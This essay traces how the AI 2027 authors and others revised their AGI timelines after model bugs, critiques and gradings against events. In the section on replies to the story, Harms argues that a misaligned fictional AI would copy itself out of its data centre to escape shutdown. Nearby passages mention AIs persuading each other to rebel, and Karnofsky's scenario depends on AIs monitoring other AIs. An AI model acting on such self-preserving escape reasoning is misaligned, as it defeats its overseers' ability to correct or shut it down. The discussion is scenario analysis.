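The forecast was supposed to extrapolate from current AI abilities but hardly depended on them, because the starting horizon doesn't appear in the formula for the limit. Johnson showed this by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to tiny fractions of a second. If AIs start with tasks that take a person 15 minutes, the curve reaches Lifland's threshold for a superhuman coder, ten working years, in about 37 months. If they start with tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, which is sixty billion times shorter, it reaches the threshold in about 45 months.

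Lifland first replied that the medians in Johnson's graph ranged from 2027 to 2035, because the full model also included slower curves. He later edited the comment to say he had changed his mind, and that the model did behave unreasonably when the horizon started very low. He admitted that he had programmed the curve crudely. Ideally, the trend would have had some chance of turning superexponential after each doubling, instead of only at the start, but he had run out of time.

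After a call with Johnson, Lifland added several changes to his to-do list. An updated model dated May 2025 let the superexponential growth start later and treated the 10% as uncertain. It also began to track the supply of research labour. Johnson had complained that the trends continued without ever being limited by a shortage of researchers or chips. The update delayed the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by about two years in both versions of the model.

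titotal asked why anyone should choose this curve at all. To show how little the data could settle, titotal fitted two curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable numbers, and they matched about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030. The other had AIs doing tasks of a few months by then. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have been at home on the authors' own blog.

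### The nine-month bug

titotal also ran the model backwards, to see whether it fitted the past. The model had AIs already making research on algorithms about 1.1 times as fast in early 2025, rising to 8.5 times by the arrival of the superhuman coder. Followed back to 2022, the same formula gave a figure of about 0.6, which would mean that AI had been slowing researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30% between 2022 and 2024.

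titotal put this down to an unjustified equation. Lifland found that he had programmed the wrong one. He had meant to make the *extra* speed grow smoothly, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code did this to the whole multiplier, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the faulty formula gives √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. The intended one gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87.

A simplified calculation shows how the faulty formula affects the forecast date. Suppose 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace remain, and AI speeds up only the half of progress that comes from algorithms. The work then takes about 31 months with the faulty formula and about 39 with the intended one. In the full simulation, fixing the bug moved the median by nine months. The authors conceded they would have caught the bug if they had checked the model against the past before publishing.

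### What the authors accepted and rejected

| Objection | Who raised it | The authors' answer |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast barely depends on the current time horizon | Johnson, then titotal | Lifland first disputed it, then accepted it, and later argued that the test was unfair |
| Early speed-ups to research are too large | titotal | Accepted, and traced to the bug |
| The curve fitted to RE-Bench scores never enters the simulation | titotal | Mostly accepted, and they dropped RE-Bench from the next model |
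| A published graph of time horizons didn't come from the model | titotal | Accepted, but they thought it a smaller mistake than titotal did |
| The model has too many parameters for eleven data points | titotal | Rejected, because they would otherwise adjust for the same factors by intuition |
| Superexponential growth gets too much weight | titotal | Rejected, and they would now give it more |

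The RE-Bench objection concerned the more complicated version of the model. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to the benchmark scores, but then entered their own estimates for when AIs would match the best humans. They defended adjusting the curve by judgement, but essentially agreed that the whole step was pointless and said they had included it partly because of their deadline.

The authors themselves found another bug in the graph long after titotal's critique. The graph showed longer time horizons for 2025 than the model produces in a typical run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. New AI results therefore looked less impressive compared with the graph than they would have compared with the model, so the bug understated the authors' case.

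The critique moved Lifland further from titotal's view on superexponential growth. The April 2025 forecast had expressed doubt that AIs would ever have an infinite time horizon. titotal objected that the forecast's curve goes to infinity, yet its own authors wouldn't endorse the one argument for that. Lifland then worked through the argument properly. METR measures a task by how long it takes people, so an infinite horizon would mean that no task people can do is too long for the AI, not that the AI could do everything.

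Lifland imagined human programmers sped up a hundred times, who could attempt a task a hundred times while an ordinary programmer does it once. If each attempt has a 2% chance of working and they can recognise a success, they will succeed about 87% of the time, above the 80% that this version of the measure requires. He wrote that the exercise "has updated me toward infinite time horizons happening". A reader's challenge had prompted it, but the reasoning was his own and led away from the reader's conclusion.

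By December he also had a better answer to the nanosecond test. He argued that how easily AIs double their time horizon should depend on how capable they are, not on the date, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. Under this rule, AIs with a 15-nanosecond horizon would need about 160 years just to reach 15 minutes.

This makes the curve more sensible, but the date still depends heavily on d, which nobody can measure well. With a first doubling time of 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 30 months if d is 0.85, 45 months if it is 0.9, and 56 months if it is 0.92. Lifland tried to check d by guessing how hard various doublings would be before looking at what his guesses implied. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks gave 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave 0.7. He called this weak evidence and settled on a median of 0.92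 for the next model.

### Whether such a forecast misleads people

titotal's complaint went beyond individual mistakes. Physicists generally want a model to have a strong theory behind it, or a record of matching data, before anyone acts on it. titotal thought this one had neither, and that the gripping story and the pages of research beside it would make casual readers trust it too much. titotal offered no alternative model, because precise yearly forecasts would only make people overconfident, and advised them to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

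The AI Futures Project replied that people can't avoid forecasting. Lifland used the example of law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. Someone who enrols without thinking about AGI is in effect assuming that it is far away, while someone who avoids all long commitments because the future is unclear is allowing for it to be close. Advice to plan for extreme uncertainty is ambiguous, since it could mean spreading the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over the next thousand years or giving some weight to the company executives who expect it soon. The group thought a flawed model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone.

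Kokotajlo added that big errors are normal in such a young field, and that they don't all make AI seem closer than it is. Correcting some key estimates in Davidson's takeoff model, which had inspired much of AI 2027's, moved its date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

The bug is a good argument for publishing, since titotal could find it only because the code was public. Mowshowitz wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that the way to get critiques this thoughtful is to "post the wrong answer (at length) on the internet" and then listen. But titotal was right to criticize the presentation. People who read the forecast in April 2025 couldn't have known that a coding error had moved the date nine months earlier. The authors only later added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

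### Lifland's median moves to 2033

Lifland first replied to titotal, on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo, that the criticisms weren't strong enough to move their overall median significantly. He later crossed this out and wrote that the resulting changes might well do so. In July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. He attributed the change to "corrections to our timelines model and downlift" in the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts.

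Downlift is a slowdown from using AI, the opposite of uplift. That month METR had published an experiment in which experienced open-source developers took about 19% longer to complete tasks when allowed to use AI tools. The timelines model assumed that AI was already speeding up research a little and would speed it up increasingly, so evidence of a slowdown undermined its starting point. Lifland didn't say how much of the two years he attributed to the experiment and how much to the corrections.

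With his inputs, all the corrections together moved the time-horizon version's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Correcting only the bug titotal found produces nine months of that 27-month delay. Much of the rest is probably due to Johnson, since the May update came out before titotal's critique and the authors said that their own ideas in the first month had a relatively small effect.

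Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder was already 2030 in April, later than the corrected model's, because he had allowed for undiscovered mistakes. That allowance should have made his forecast move less than the model's when mistakes were found, but it moved almost as far. He may have wanted to keep an allowance for remaining errors, or METR's experiment may have caused much of the change.

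Even close observers can mix up the causes of these changes. In the same post, Mowshowitz wrote that events since publication had moved Kokotajlo's forecast from 2027 to 2028, but Kokotajlo had announced the change in February 2025, before *AI 2027* came out.

### A new model and smaller speed-ups

In November 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI again, to 2035, because of intermediate results from a replacement model. The authors released it in December as the AI Futures Model, which combines the two old versions and forecasts both timelines and takeoff.

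The new model tracks effective compute, the computing power a company would need to train an AI of a given ability using the methods of some fixed year. Better algorithms therefore raise effective compute even without more chips. As effective compute grows, the AIs' time horizon increases until it reaches the level the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs. The forecaster can add a further gap for whatever the time horizon leaves out. Along the way, AIs take over more of the coding and speed up the research that produces better algorithms.

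Several features of the simulation address critics' objections. It starts in 2012, so anyone can compare its early years with what happened, and the authors used their estimates of past AI speed-ups when they set it up. The AI Futures Project explained shortly before the release that the simulation also accounts properly for diminishing returns, meaning that each new software improvement takes more research effort. It also models coding ability separately from the ability to choose good experiments, because an AI could excel at one and remain mediocre at the other.

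The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. The authors attributed this mainly to smaller speed-ups from AI before coding is fully automated. In the simplified calculation above, the faulty formula cut a 60-month wait to 31 months because of help from AIs that didn't exist yet, so a forecaster who expects less of that help will put the date years later. The old model also forecast a more demanding milestone, the superhuman coder, so comparing the same milestone would probably show a longer delay.

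titotal's backward run was the first public sign that the early speed-ups were too large, but the bug behind it explains less than a year of the change. The authors found most of the rest by rebuilding the model. Lifland's move from 2033 to 2035 is therefore best credited to the supporting model, with titotal as an indirect influence. Nothing in his explanation refers to the story.

### The time it takes to retrain an AI

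For months after its release, the new model still left out an obvious delay, the time it takes to train a new AI. A better algorithm doesn't improve the AIs already running, so the company has to train a new one with it. Without this delay, each discovery in the model could immediately help with the next one.

In August 2026 the authors added the training of the leading AI to the simulation. This slowed the takeoff somewhat and made very fast takeoffs less likely. They didn't credit anyone with noticing the omission. The change also lets them estimate what would happen if governments reduced the computing power available for AI development, the sort of policy they had just spent a year describing in *AI 2040*. Writing that scenario may have led them to add training to the simulation, but they didn't say so.

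The omission made the authors more cautious about the model in general. Halstead, publishing a forecast with the group for the first time, suspected that the model was missing other steps that researchers can't do in parallel, and so made the takeoff last at least six months in a quarter of the simulations. Lifland again set his own date for the Automated Coder later than the model's, but the gap was smaller than in 2025 because he thought simple bugs were now less likely.

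### Replies to the story

None of these faults shows that anything in the story is wrong. Lifland said on AXRP that the timelines and takeoff forecasts were mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. Correcting the code lowered the estimated probability that the story's events would happen in 2027, but it didn't affect the story's account of how a government would respond to a leak or what a misaligned AI would do next.

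Max Harms addressed those questions in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a month-by-month response written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Harms expected a similar ending, with humans losing control in 2028 instead of late 2027. But Harms expected the events leading up to it to be messier, with several companies nearly tied, worse security and a mostly indifferent public.

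Some of the objections are about mechanisms the scenario leaves out. AI 2027 has one American company well ahead of its competitors, but researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results, and Harms thought this would keep the companies close together. Companies also need to impress investors and recruits, so they would release their best AIs sooner than the fictional company does. As AIs took over the research, combining the work of so many of them would take more and more computing power. Some AIs might also start persuading one another to rebel.

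Harms also found what looks like a plot hole. Agent-4, the misaligned AI in the story, doesn't try to escape from its data centre, and *AI 2027* implies that it has no reason to. Harms answered that it has one, because in the slowdown ending a committee might shut it down. An AI that clever would foresee this, not least because it would have read *AI 2027*. Harms expected it to copy itself elsewhere, prepare for a shutdown, and perhaps offer its services to a country willing to host it.

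This objection would require the most rewriting, since both endings depend on Agent-4 staying put while the committee decides. There is no sign that it changed the authors' minds. When someone, apparently Kokotajlo, conceded in the essay's comments the point about the gap between companies, he cited the previous six months of events, not Harms's argument. Harms had also doubted that China would suddenly "wake up" and centralise its AI research in mid-2026. The authors later graded that chapter as more of a miss, but their reason was that it hadn't happened.

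titotal answered the story with another story, a scenario called "Slopworld", written for a contest that the authors ran. The AI Futures Project praised it and recommended it to readers who wanted to understand the future titotal expects, though titotal had said that it wasn't a forecast. The authors didn't report changing any belief because of it.

Critics can change a forecaster's mind more easily by finding a bug in a model than by finding a hole in a scenario's plot, because both sides can run the code. After Lifland saw the backward run, he could calculate how much the mistake had affected the results. Nobody can run Agent-4, a fictional AI in the scenario, to settle a disagreement about the plot. Harms called most of the disagreements quibbles and guessed that the authors had similar ones among themselves, which gave them little reason to announce a change.

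Lifland came closest to conceding a fault in the story as a whole. Harms had called the scenario unrealistically smooth, since wars, terrorist attacks and new laws would interrupt real events, and some surprises could slow AI down by more than any could speed it up. Without mentioning Harms, Lifland told Filan on AXRP that the team probably hadn't included enough such surprises and that "maybe we should have sampled more crazy things happening". He added that critics would have attacked any particular surprise as unlikely.

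## AI 2027 as a yardstick for later forecasts

A scenario can also change its authors' minds long after they finish it, because they can compare its dates with what happens. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), which the AI Futures Project published ten months after *AI 2027*, describes how to do this. You first check whether events are roughly following the scenario. If they are, you estimate how fast they are moving along it and move the remaining dates earlier or later to match.

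The new information in such an update comes from events, not from the text. But the authors could measure events against their forecasts only because they had committed to dates for revenue, computing power, benchmark scores and much else. A plain list of dated predictions would provide most of the same benefit, though a story also describes a path, which makes it easier to judge whether events have departed from it.

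### Stretching the dates

*AI 2027* begins in April 2025, or 2025.25, and the authors take the start of 2027 as the story's date for an Automated Coder. That is 1.75 years. If real progress runs at a fraction p of the story's pace, the Automated Coder arrives at

2025.25 + 1.75 / p.

At 75% of the pace, the 1.75 years become 2.33 and the date is mid-2027. At 60% they become 2.92, which gives early 2028. The AI Futures Project published both of these dates in August 2026. The other rows put paces from its two gradings into the same formula:

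| Pace | Where it comes from | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest overall figure, February | April 2028 |
| 60% | Kokotajlo's slower case, August | March 2028 |
| 65% | Headline figure, February | December 2027 |
| 70% | Bottom of the range, August | October 2027 |
| 75% | Kokotajlo's main case, August | Start of August 2027 |
| 84% | Median of the single predictions, February | May 2027 |
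| 90% | Top of the range, August | March 2027 |

The table covers only thirteen months, partly because the formula treats the story's dates as exact and assumes a constant pace. If the milestone is the story's superhuman coder of March 2027, a 75% pace gives late October instead of the start of August.

The authors didn't expect the pace to stay the same either. In February they projected the scenario's whole takeoff at 65% of its original pace, which put it between late 2027 and mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers, which moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The August formula leaves out this correction, which is larger than the effect of raising the pace from 65% to 75%.

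### What the authors measured

The February grading compared fifteen numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. These were some of the main results:

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
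| AI's speed-up of software research | Already noticeable in early 2025 | Late 2025 was about where the authors had thought early 2025 was |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while scores on the coding test had risen by about a fifth of the predicted gain. Whether the time horizon was ahead or behind depended on the baseline. AIs were improving at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph the authors had published in 2025.

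To get a single figure, the authors averaged within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then across categories. Different versions of this method gave 58–66%. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, while they were mainly unsure how capable an AI a given amount of computing power would produce, and they could track capabilities directly. That is a sensible reason, but choosing 65% or 84% moves the forecast date for the Automated Coder by about seven months without any new evidence.

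In a later note on the February post, Lifland and Kokotajlo said that by July the pace looked more like 75%. The full August review gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the measures and how they were combined. Part of the rise could come from a change of method. The August review excluded the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor result on the coding test. It also excluded the computing predictions for late 2025, many of which had been on pace, so not all the removals favoured a higher figure. It left out the computing budget of the largest Chinese company because there was too little data, and it began estimating the speed-up from public AIs separately from the speed-up inside companies.

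The research speed-up is the hardest measure to grade. The authors had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, before METR's experiment with open-source developers came out. Lowering that estimate lowered the real-world starting point, which made reality look far behind the scenario even though the speed-up had grown a good deal during 2025. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said this arguably made the grade too harsh. The grade is fair as a measure of how much AI was helping, since the world really was behind the scenario, but the growth is a better measure of how fast the world is catching up.

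An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found a pace closer to the scenario's. By the end of September 2025, events had essentially met every prediction for August, about a month late. Covering five months of the scenario in six is a pace of about 83%, but these were the easiest predictions to verify. Two readers of the February post also compared its 65% with their own impressions. One would have guessed 75–80%. The other was surprised by the figure because reality had felt slower than the scenario, but not by too much.

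### Where the story missed

Measuring the pace of events against the story makes sense only if they are following its path, and the authors judged that in a separate review of the text. They thought most of the story's descriptions of 2025 were right. In the story, companies advertise AI agents that can order a burrito, but few people use them, while coding agents start to change programmers' work. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it showed the agent booking a trip, and the product also struggled to find users.

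The biggest difference in that review was the lead in the race between companies, which the authors now put at zero to two months instead of three to nine. One reader asked which company they thought was ahead, since different companies led in different areas.

The chapter for mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes getting more computing power a priority. In August 2026 the authors wrote that they weren't China experts but would probably have heard if this had happened. They thought China and other countries had become somewhat more alert to AGI. Kokotajlo had made a similar point on the 80,000 Hours podcast soon after *AI 2027* came out. Asked why China hadn't woken up yet, he said that many governments were already waking up and that there were degrees of it. He expected governments eventually to see a rival's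 intelligence explosion much as they would see a hostile neighbour's nuclear programme.

If China can wake up by degrees, it is hard to say when that prediction has failed. The predicted merger is easier to check, and it hadn't happened. Other details about China held up better. AI 2027 puts China's best models about six months behind the American leader, and by one combined measure of AI ability the real gap was about seven months. Its estimate that China has 12% of the world's AI computing power also still seemed reasonable.

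The authors called public attention to AI their biggest numerical error. The survey they used to track it showed no progress, but they felt that AI had become much more prominent over the past year and wondered whether they should have picked another measure. Perhaps they should have, though forecasters seldom look for a better survey when the first one agrees with them. It also isn't clear that public attention belongs in the calculation, since public worry doesn't make AI more capable. Leaving it out would make the calculated pace faster and the forecast earlier.

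### Kokotajlo's median moves to the end of 2030

While real events were falling behind the scenario's timeline, Kokotajlo's forecasts were getting later. His median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and the end of 2029 that August. In November he said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", and by January 2026 his median was December 2030.

The conversation with Greenblatt in August and the work on the AI Futures Model are likelier to have moved his forecast than the comparison with the scenario, though he didn't say how much each contributed. He gave the November figure right after agreeing that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, but he had already expected the world to be slower than the story. At 65% of the story's pace, the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. His original median of 2028 falls inside that period, so a pace of 65% was no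 reason to add more than two years.

Newspapers made the change look much larger. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, and the Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and the Washington Post ran similar articles. According to the AI Futures Project, most of them compared the old modal year, 2027, with the new model's median estimates. The Washington Post also compared 2027 with Kokotajlo's new medians. His own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, if "2028" means the middle of that year.

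Four of the five also attributed the wrong forecast to Kokotajlo. By default, the new model's website showed dates based on Lifland's estimates, and the reporters took these for Kokotajlo's. Lifland's median for AGI that month was January 2035, four years later than Kokotajlo's. The authors accepted some of the blame, since they hadn't published their old medians or their new modal years very prominently. They changed the website to show Kokotajlo's estimates first and added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*.

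Voss (2026) was still repeating the mistake in October 2026, reporting in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that in January Kokotajlo had pushed back his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. By October, Kokotajlo had twice moved his forecasts earlier.

### The dates move earlier again

These are the two authors' medians for the Automated Coder during 2026:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
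|---|---|---|
| January | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier, which would put Kokotajlo's around mid-2029 and Lifland's around mid-2033. They had assumed that AIs' time horizons doubled every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now estimated four months and Lifland four and a half. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one. As secondary support for the earlier dates, the AI Futures Project added that the Automated Coder would also arrive in 2028 if events kept to about 65% of the story's pace.

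By August the authors had two more ways to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, a gain of 1 over the unaided speed. An Automated Coder would make it about twenty times as fast, a gain of 19, and going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, that is 21 months, or May 2028. The full model gives earlier dates because the doublings get faster as AIs take over more of the work.

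Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods and the stretched story all gave nearly the same answer. He adopted the model's date, then made it one month earlier because of the comparison with *AI 2027*. Without that change, his median would presumably have been December 2027. The stretched story gave the start of August, so he moved roughly a quarter of the way towards it.

The only estimate of this method's influence is one month, and that may count some evidence twice, because the authors grade the story partly by time horizons, revenue and coding speed-ups, which the model's three methods also use. If revenue rises quickly, both the model and the stretched story will give an earlier date. The authors also acknowledged that their existing views might have unconsciously biased their choice of inputs for the model, although they had tried not to look at the results first.

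Lifland's main adjustments were for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data, and didn't include the comparison. He was also much more uncertain than Kokotajlo. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of an Automated Coder by April 2030, while Lifland didn't reach 90% until October 2070. Halstead's median was January 2029, between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians.

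### Five months ahead of the story

The November update used the scenario differently. METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast on a score that combines many tests as they had before October 2025. It guessed that AI was now responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would be making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be.

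According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the authors used their model to reproduce *AI 2027*'s approximate trend and found that it didn't reach a 1.7-fold speed-up until about April 2027. The actual speed-up reached that level in early November 2026, five months earlier. In August, even Kokotajlo's simulations had given this less than a 4% chance.

The AI Futures Project judged that the world was behind the AI 2027 scenario in August and ahead of it in November, but it had changed the measure. The August figure combined many predictions, and AI's contribution to research was one of the slowest. The November figure measured only AI's contribution to overall progress, using METR's new estimate. On that measure, the world had covered 24 months of the scenario in 19, or about 126% of the scenario's pace. Applying the August formula to that pace would put the Automated Coder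 in August 2026, the same month in which Kokotajlo gave a median of November 2027.

Lifland and colleagues listed six methods for their new forecast and sensibly didn't include stretching the AI 2027 scenario among them. One method extrapolated the recent trend in AIs' research judgement and gave July or September 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Another extrapolated employees' reports of how much AI helped them and gave mid-2028. Their model, restricted to simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, gave February 2027. Readers could use the scenario to judge how large the surprise was, but METR's report caused the update. After that report, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down.

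The five-month lead is less certain than it sounds. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old speed, depending on how difficult it assumed the tests were. The 80% was explicitly a guess, and Anthropic had removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

Some observers thought forecasters had reacted too strongly. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He added that many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR's evidence was only about automating AI research. People who expect AGI much later often accept that AI research could be automated soon, but doubt that automated researchers could then quickly produce an AI that outdoes experts in every other field,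 where data may be much harder to collect.

Tadepalli's objection also applies to using AI 2027 as a yardstick. All the gradings cover the story's first year and a half, when AIs mostly help human researchers. The takeoff comes later, in 2027, and stretching the story's dates assumes that it will lag the story by the same proportion as the earlier steps.

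## Other writers: Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Critch

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Alexander all worked on *AI 2027*, so their cases can't show whether people outside that team change their minds when they picture the future in detail. Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky, Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch weren't on the team, and each pictured the future in detail between 2021 and 2023. They did talk to one another, though. Cotra and Karnofsky both thanked Christiano for discussions behind their work, and Cotra also thanked Kokotajlo.

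### Cotra's lower bar

Kokotajlo used Cotra's cost projections in his 2021 story. She worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and spent much of 2019 and 2020 on a report about transformative AI, usually defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computing power the human brain uses and how much would be needed to train an AI model on that scale, then projected when someone could afford that much computing power.

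In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she reported that her forecast had moved much earlier:

| | 2020 | August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | About 2032 | About 2026 |
| 50% chance by | About 2050 | About 2040 |
| 60% chance by | About 2064 | About 2050 |
| Chance by 2036 | 15% | 35% |

Cotra calculated that what she had seen and thought of since 2020 was about three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. But she also said that her 2020 numbers had varied a good deal, and that she would have given different ones on different days. When Stein-Perlman (2022) shared the update under the title *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, a reader suggested adding the word "median" and the roughly 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, so that nobody would assume they were safe until 2040.

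Cotra gave seven reasons for moving earlier, roughly in order of importance:

| Reason | What it changed | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| A more specific and lower bar | AI has to automate most of AI research, not nearly all remote work | Discussion with Christiano, Carl Shulman and others |
| AIs may not need to learn new skills quickly | Cheaper training might be enough | The lower bar, and discussion with Shulman, Kokotajlo and others |
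| Scaled-up language models as a separate case | More weight on the cheapest kind of training | A change to her model |
| Research speeds up as AI becomes useful | Faster progress than past trends imply | A point from Shulman and research by Davidson |
| Deep learning had not hit a wall | Slightly more confidence in her method | Events |
| Some benchmark scores had risen surprisingly fast | Earlier dates, but she wasn't sure by how much | Events |
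| Computing was already cheaper than she had assumed | Nearly ten times as much computing per dollar in 2020 | A correction to her model |

Cotra had weaker reasons for moving her forecast later. Companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into useful products, and new research suggested that training a model of a given size takes more data than she had assumed.

The first reason on the list is the closest to scenario writing. In 2020 Cotra imagined that a transformative AI would have to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research, and that automated scientists would then speed up technology in general. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because this would soon produce better AIs that could automate science as well.

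She illustrated the difference with round numbers. Suppose AI researchers would need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist. If they already have AIs that make their field progress ten times as fast, they will need only one year.

This very short story puts two events in order, without calendar dates or any account of how companies or governments would behave. It still changed Cotra's forecast in the way scenario writers hope for, because she asked what would happen just before the event she was forecasting and concluded that it would bring the event closer. She may not have thought of it herself, since she credited discussion with others.

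It is also partly a change of definition. Cotra herself called the new milestone a lower bar, and a forecaster who lowers the bar will get an earlier date even if nothing in the world has changed. In her example, though, the definition matters much less than the order of events. The old forecast puts the AI scientist ten years after the starting date. The new milestone has already arrived by the starting date, so the forecast moves ten years earlier. Under the old definition it would still move nine years earlier, because the AI scientist now takes one year instead of ten. (The ten years in the example are invented and have nothing to do with the ten years by which her median moved.)

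The lower bar also strengthened the next two reasons. Training is expensive if an AI has to work on each task for a long time before it gets feedback. Cotra had put the typical time at several hours, mainly because she thought a transformative AI would have to practise learning whole new skills. A language model gets feedback after the equivalent of about a second. AI research suits this cheaper training better than other sciences do. Developers have huge amounts of code to train on, and most of the reasoning behind code is visible in the code itself, whereas a published biology paper leaves out some of the thinking behind the experiment.

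Cotra didn't say how much of the ten-year shift came from any one reason. If her ranking is right and the effects simply add up, the top reason must account for at least a seventh of the shift, or about a year and a half, and could account for most of it.

A reader objected to the reason itself, citing the compute bottleneck, which still troubled Alexander in 2026. On the two benchmarks that had most surprised forecasters, researchers had combined fairly simple methods with massive amounts of compute.

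Another reader noticed that Cotra's forecast gave a 10% chance by 2026, only five percentage points more by 2030, and then another twenty points by 2036. In what appears to be her reply, Cotra agreed that 10% by 2026 looked a bit high and said she was tempted to move the 10% mark to 2027 or 2028, though that kind of intuition could easily change from day to day.

She also acknowledged a possible bias that applies to anyone who writes scenarios. She spent most of her time "visualizing concrete worlds in which things move fast" and hardly any on slow ones, which are less gripping and harder to picture because more will have changed before transformative AI arrives. This habit may have made her median earlier. Her social circle pushed her in the same direction, since for two years she had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and very rarely that they were too short. But she also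 had a motive to update too little, because she worried that a large change would make her earlier views look unreasonable.

### Karnofsky's stories of luck

Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote four stories in which powerful AI arrives soon, in a world much like today's. Three end well, but in the other, *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Karnofsky, 2023), the world tries to avert a disaster and fails.

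Karnofsky didn't expect any of his scenarios to come true. In an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said that his brain works better with specifics. He compared the method to the way a mathematician studies a concrete example, notices a pattern, and then checks whether the pattern still seems true without the example.

Karnofsky said the stories had highlighted for him how important information security is. He found it hard to write a story that ended well unless people kept the AI from being stolen and misused. He also kept needing a way to stop dangerous AIs, since building safe ones doesn't prevent someone else from building dangerous ones.

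These are views about how things work, and he traced them to the stories. But he didn't say that he had previously thought security unimportant, and the stories give limited support for the conclusion that it matters. An author who wants a happy ending has to rule out every disaster, so any serious danger will appear in every story as something that doesn't happen. The pattern can show that theft would be ruinous, but not how likely theft is or how much improving security would help.

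Two of the happy stories depend on a leading AI company and a monitoring organisation making many good decisions. In *Success without dignity* (2023), Karnofsky tried to write a success without them. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that humanity's chances were so poor that people should aim to fail with dignity. Karnofsky assumed that the groups working on AI risk would barely grow and would make no surprising discoveries. He then looked for a way in which people could still get through:

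1. Companies build AIs with roughly human abilities and train them with human feedback. The AIs either learn to do what people want or cooperate because they are too weak to take over.
2. Simple precautions catch some of the failures. For example, companies train some AIs to find evidence that other AIs are dangerous.
3. Huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment, and in a few months they do as much research as people could do in thousands of years.
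4. Safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and help to keep them in check.

Karnofsky put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover under these conditions at more than 10%. He thought the burden of proof was on people who considered avoiding one hopeless, since a takeover is a fairly specific event. He also thought it relevant that he could "at least picture success", though he granted that his picture might be wishful. The story was therefore part of his case for hope, but he gave no earlier figure and didn't say that writing it had made him more hopeful.

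One reader accepted that Karnofsky could tell a coherent story of success but found it far-fetched that luck could bring it about. The reader argued that the inventors of social media had shown little foresight about its effects, and that people rarely seem in control of new technology. For AI to go well, the reader thought, people would need an unusual change for the better, not just the absence of a catastrophe.

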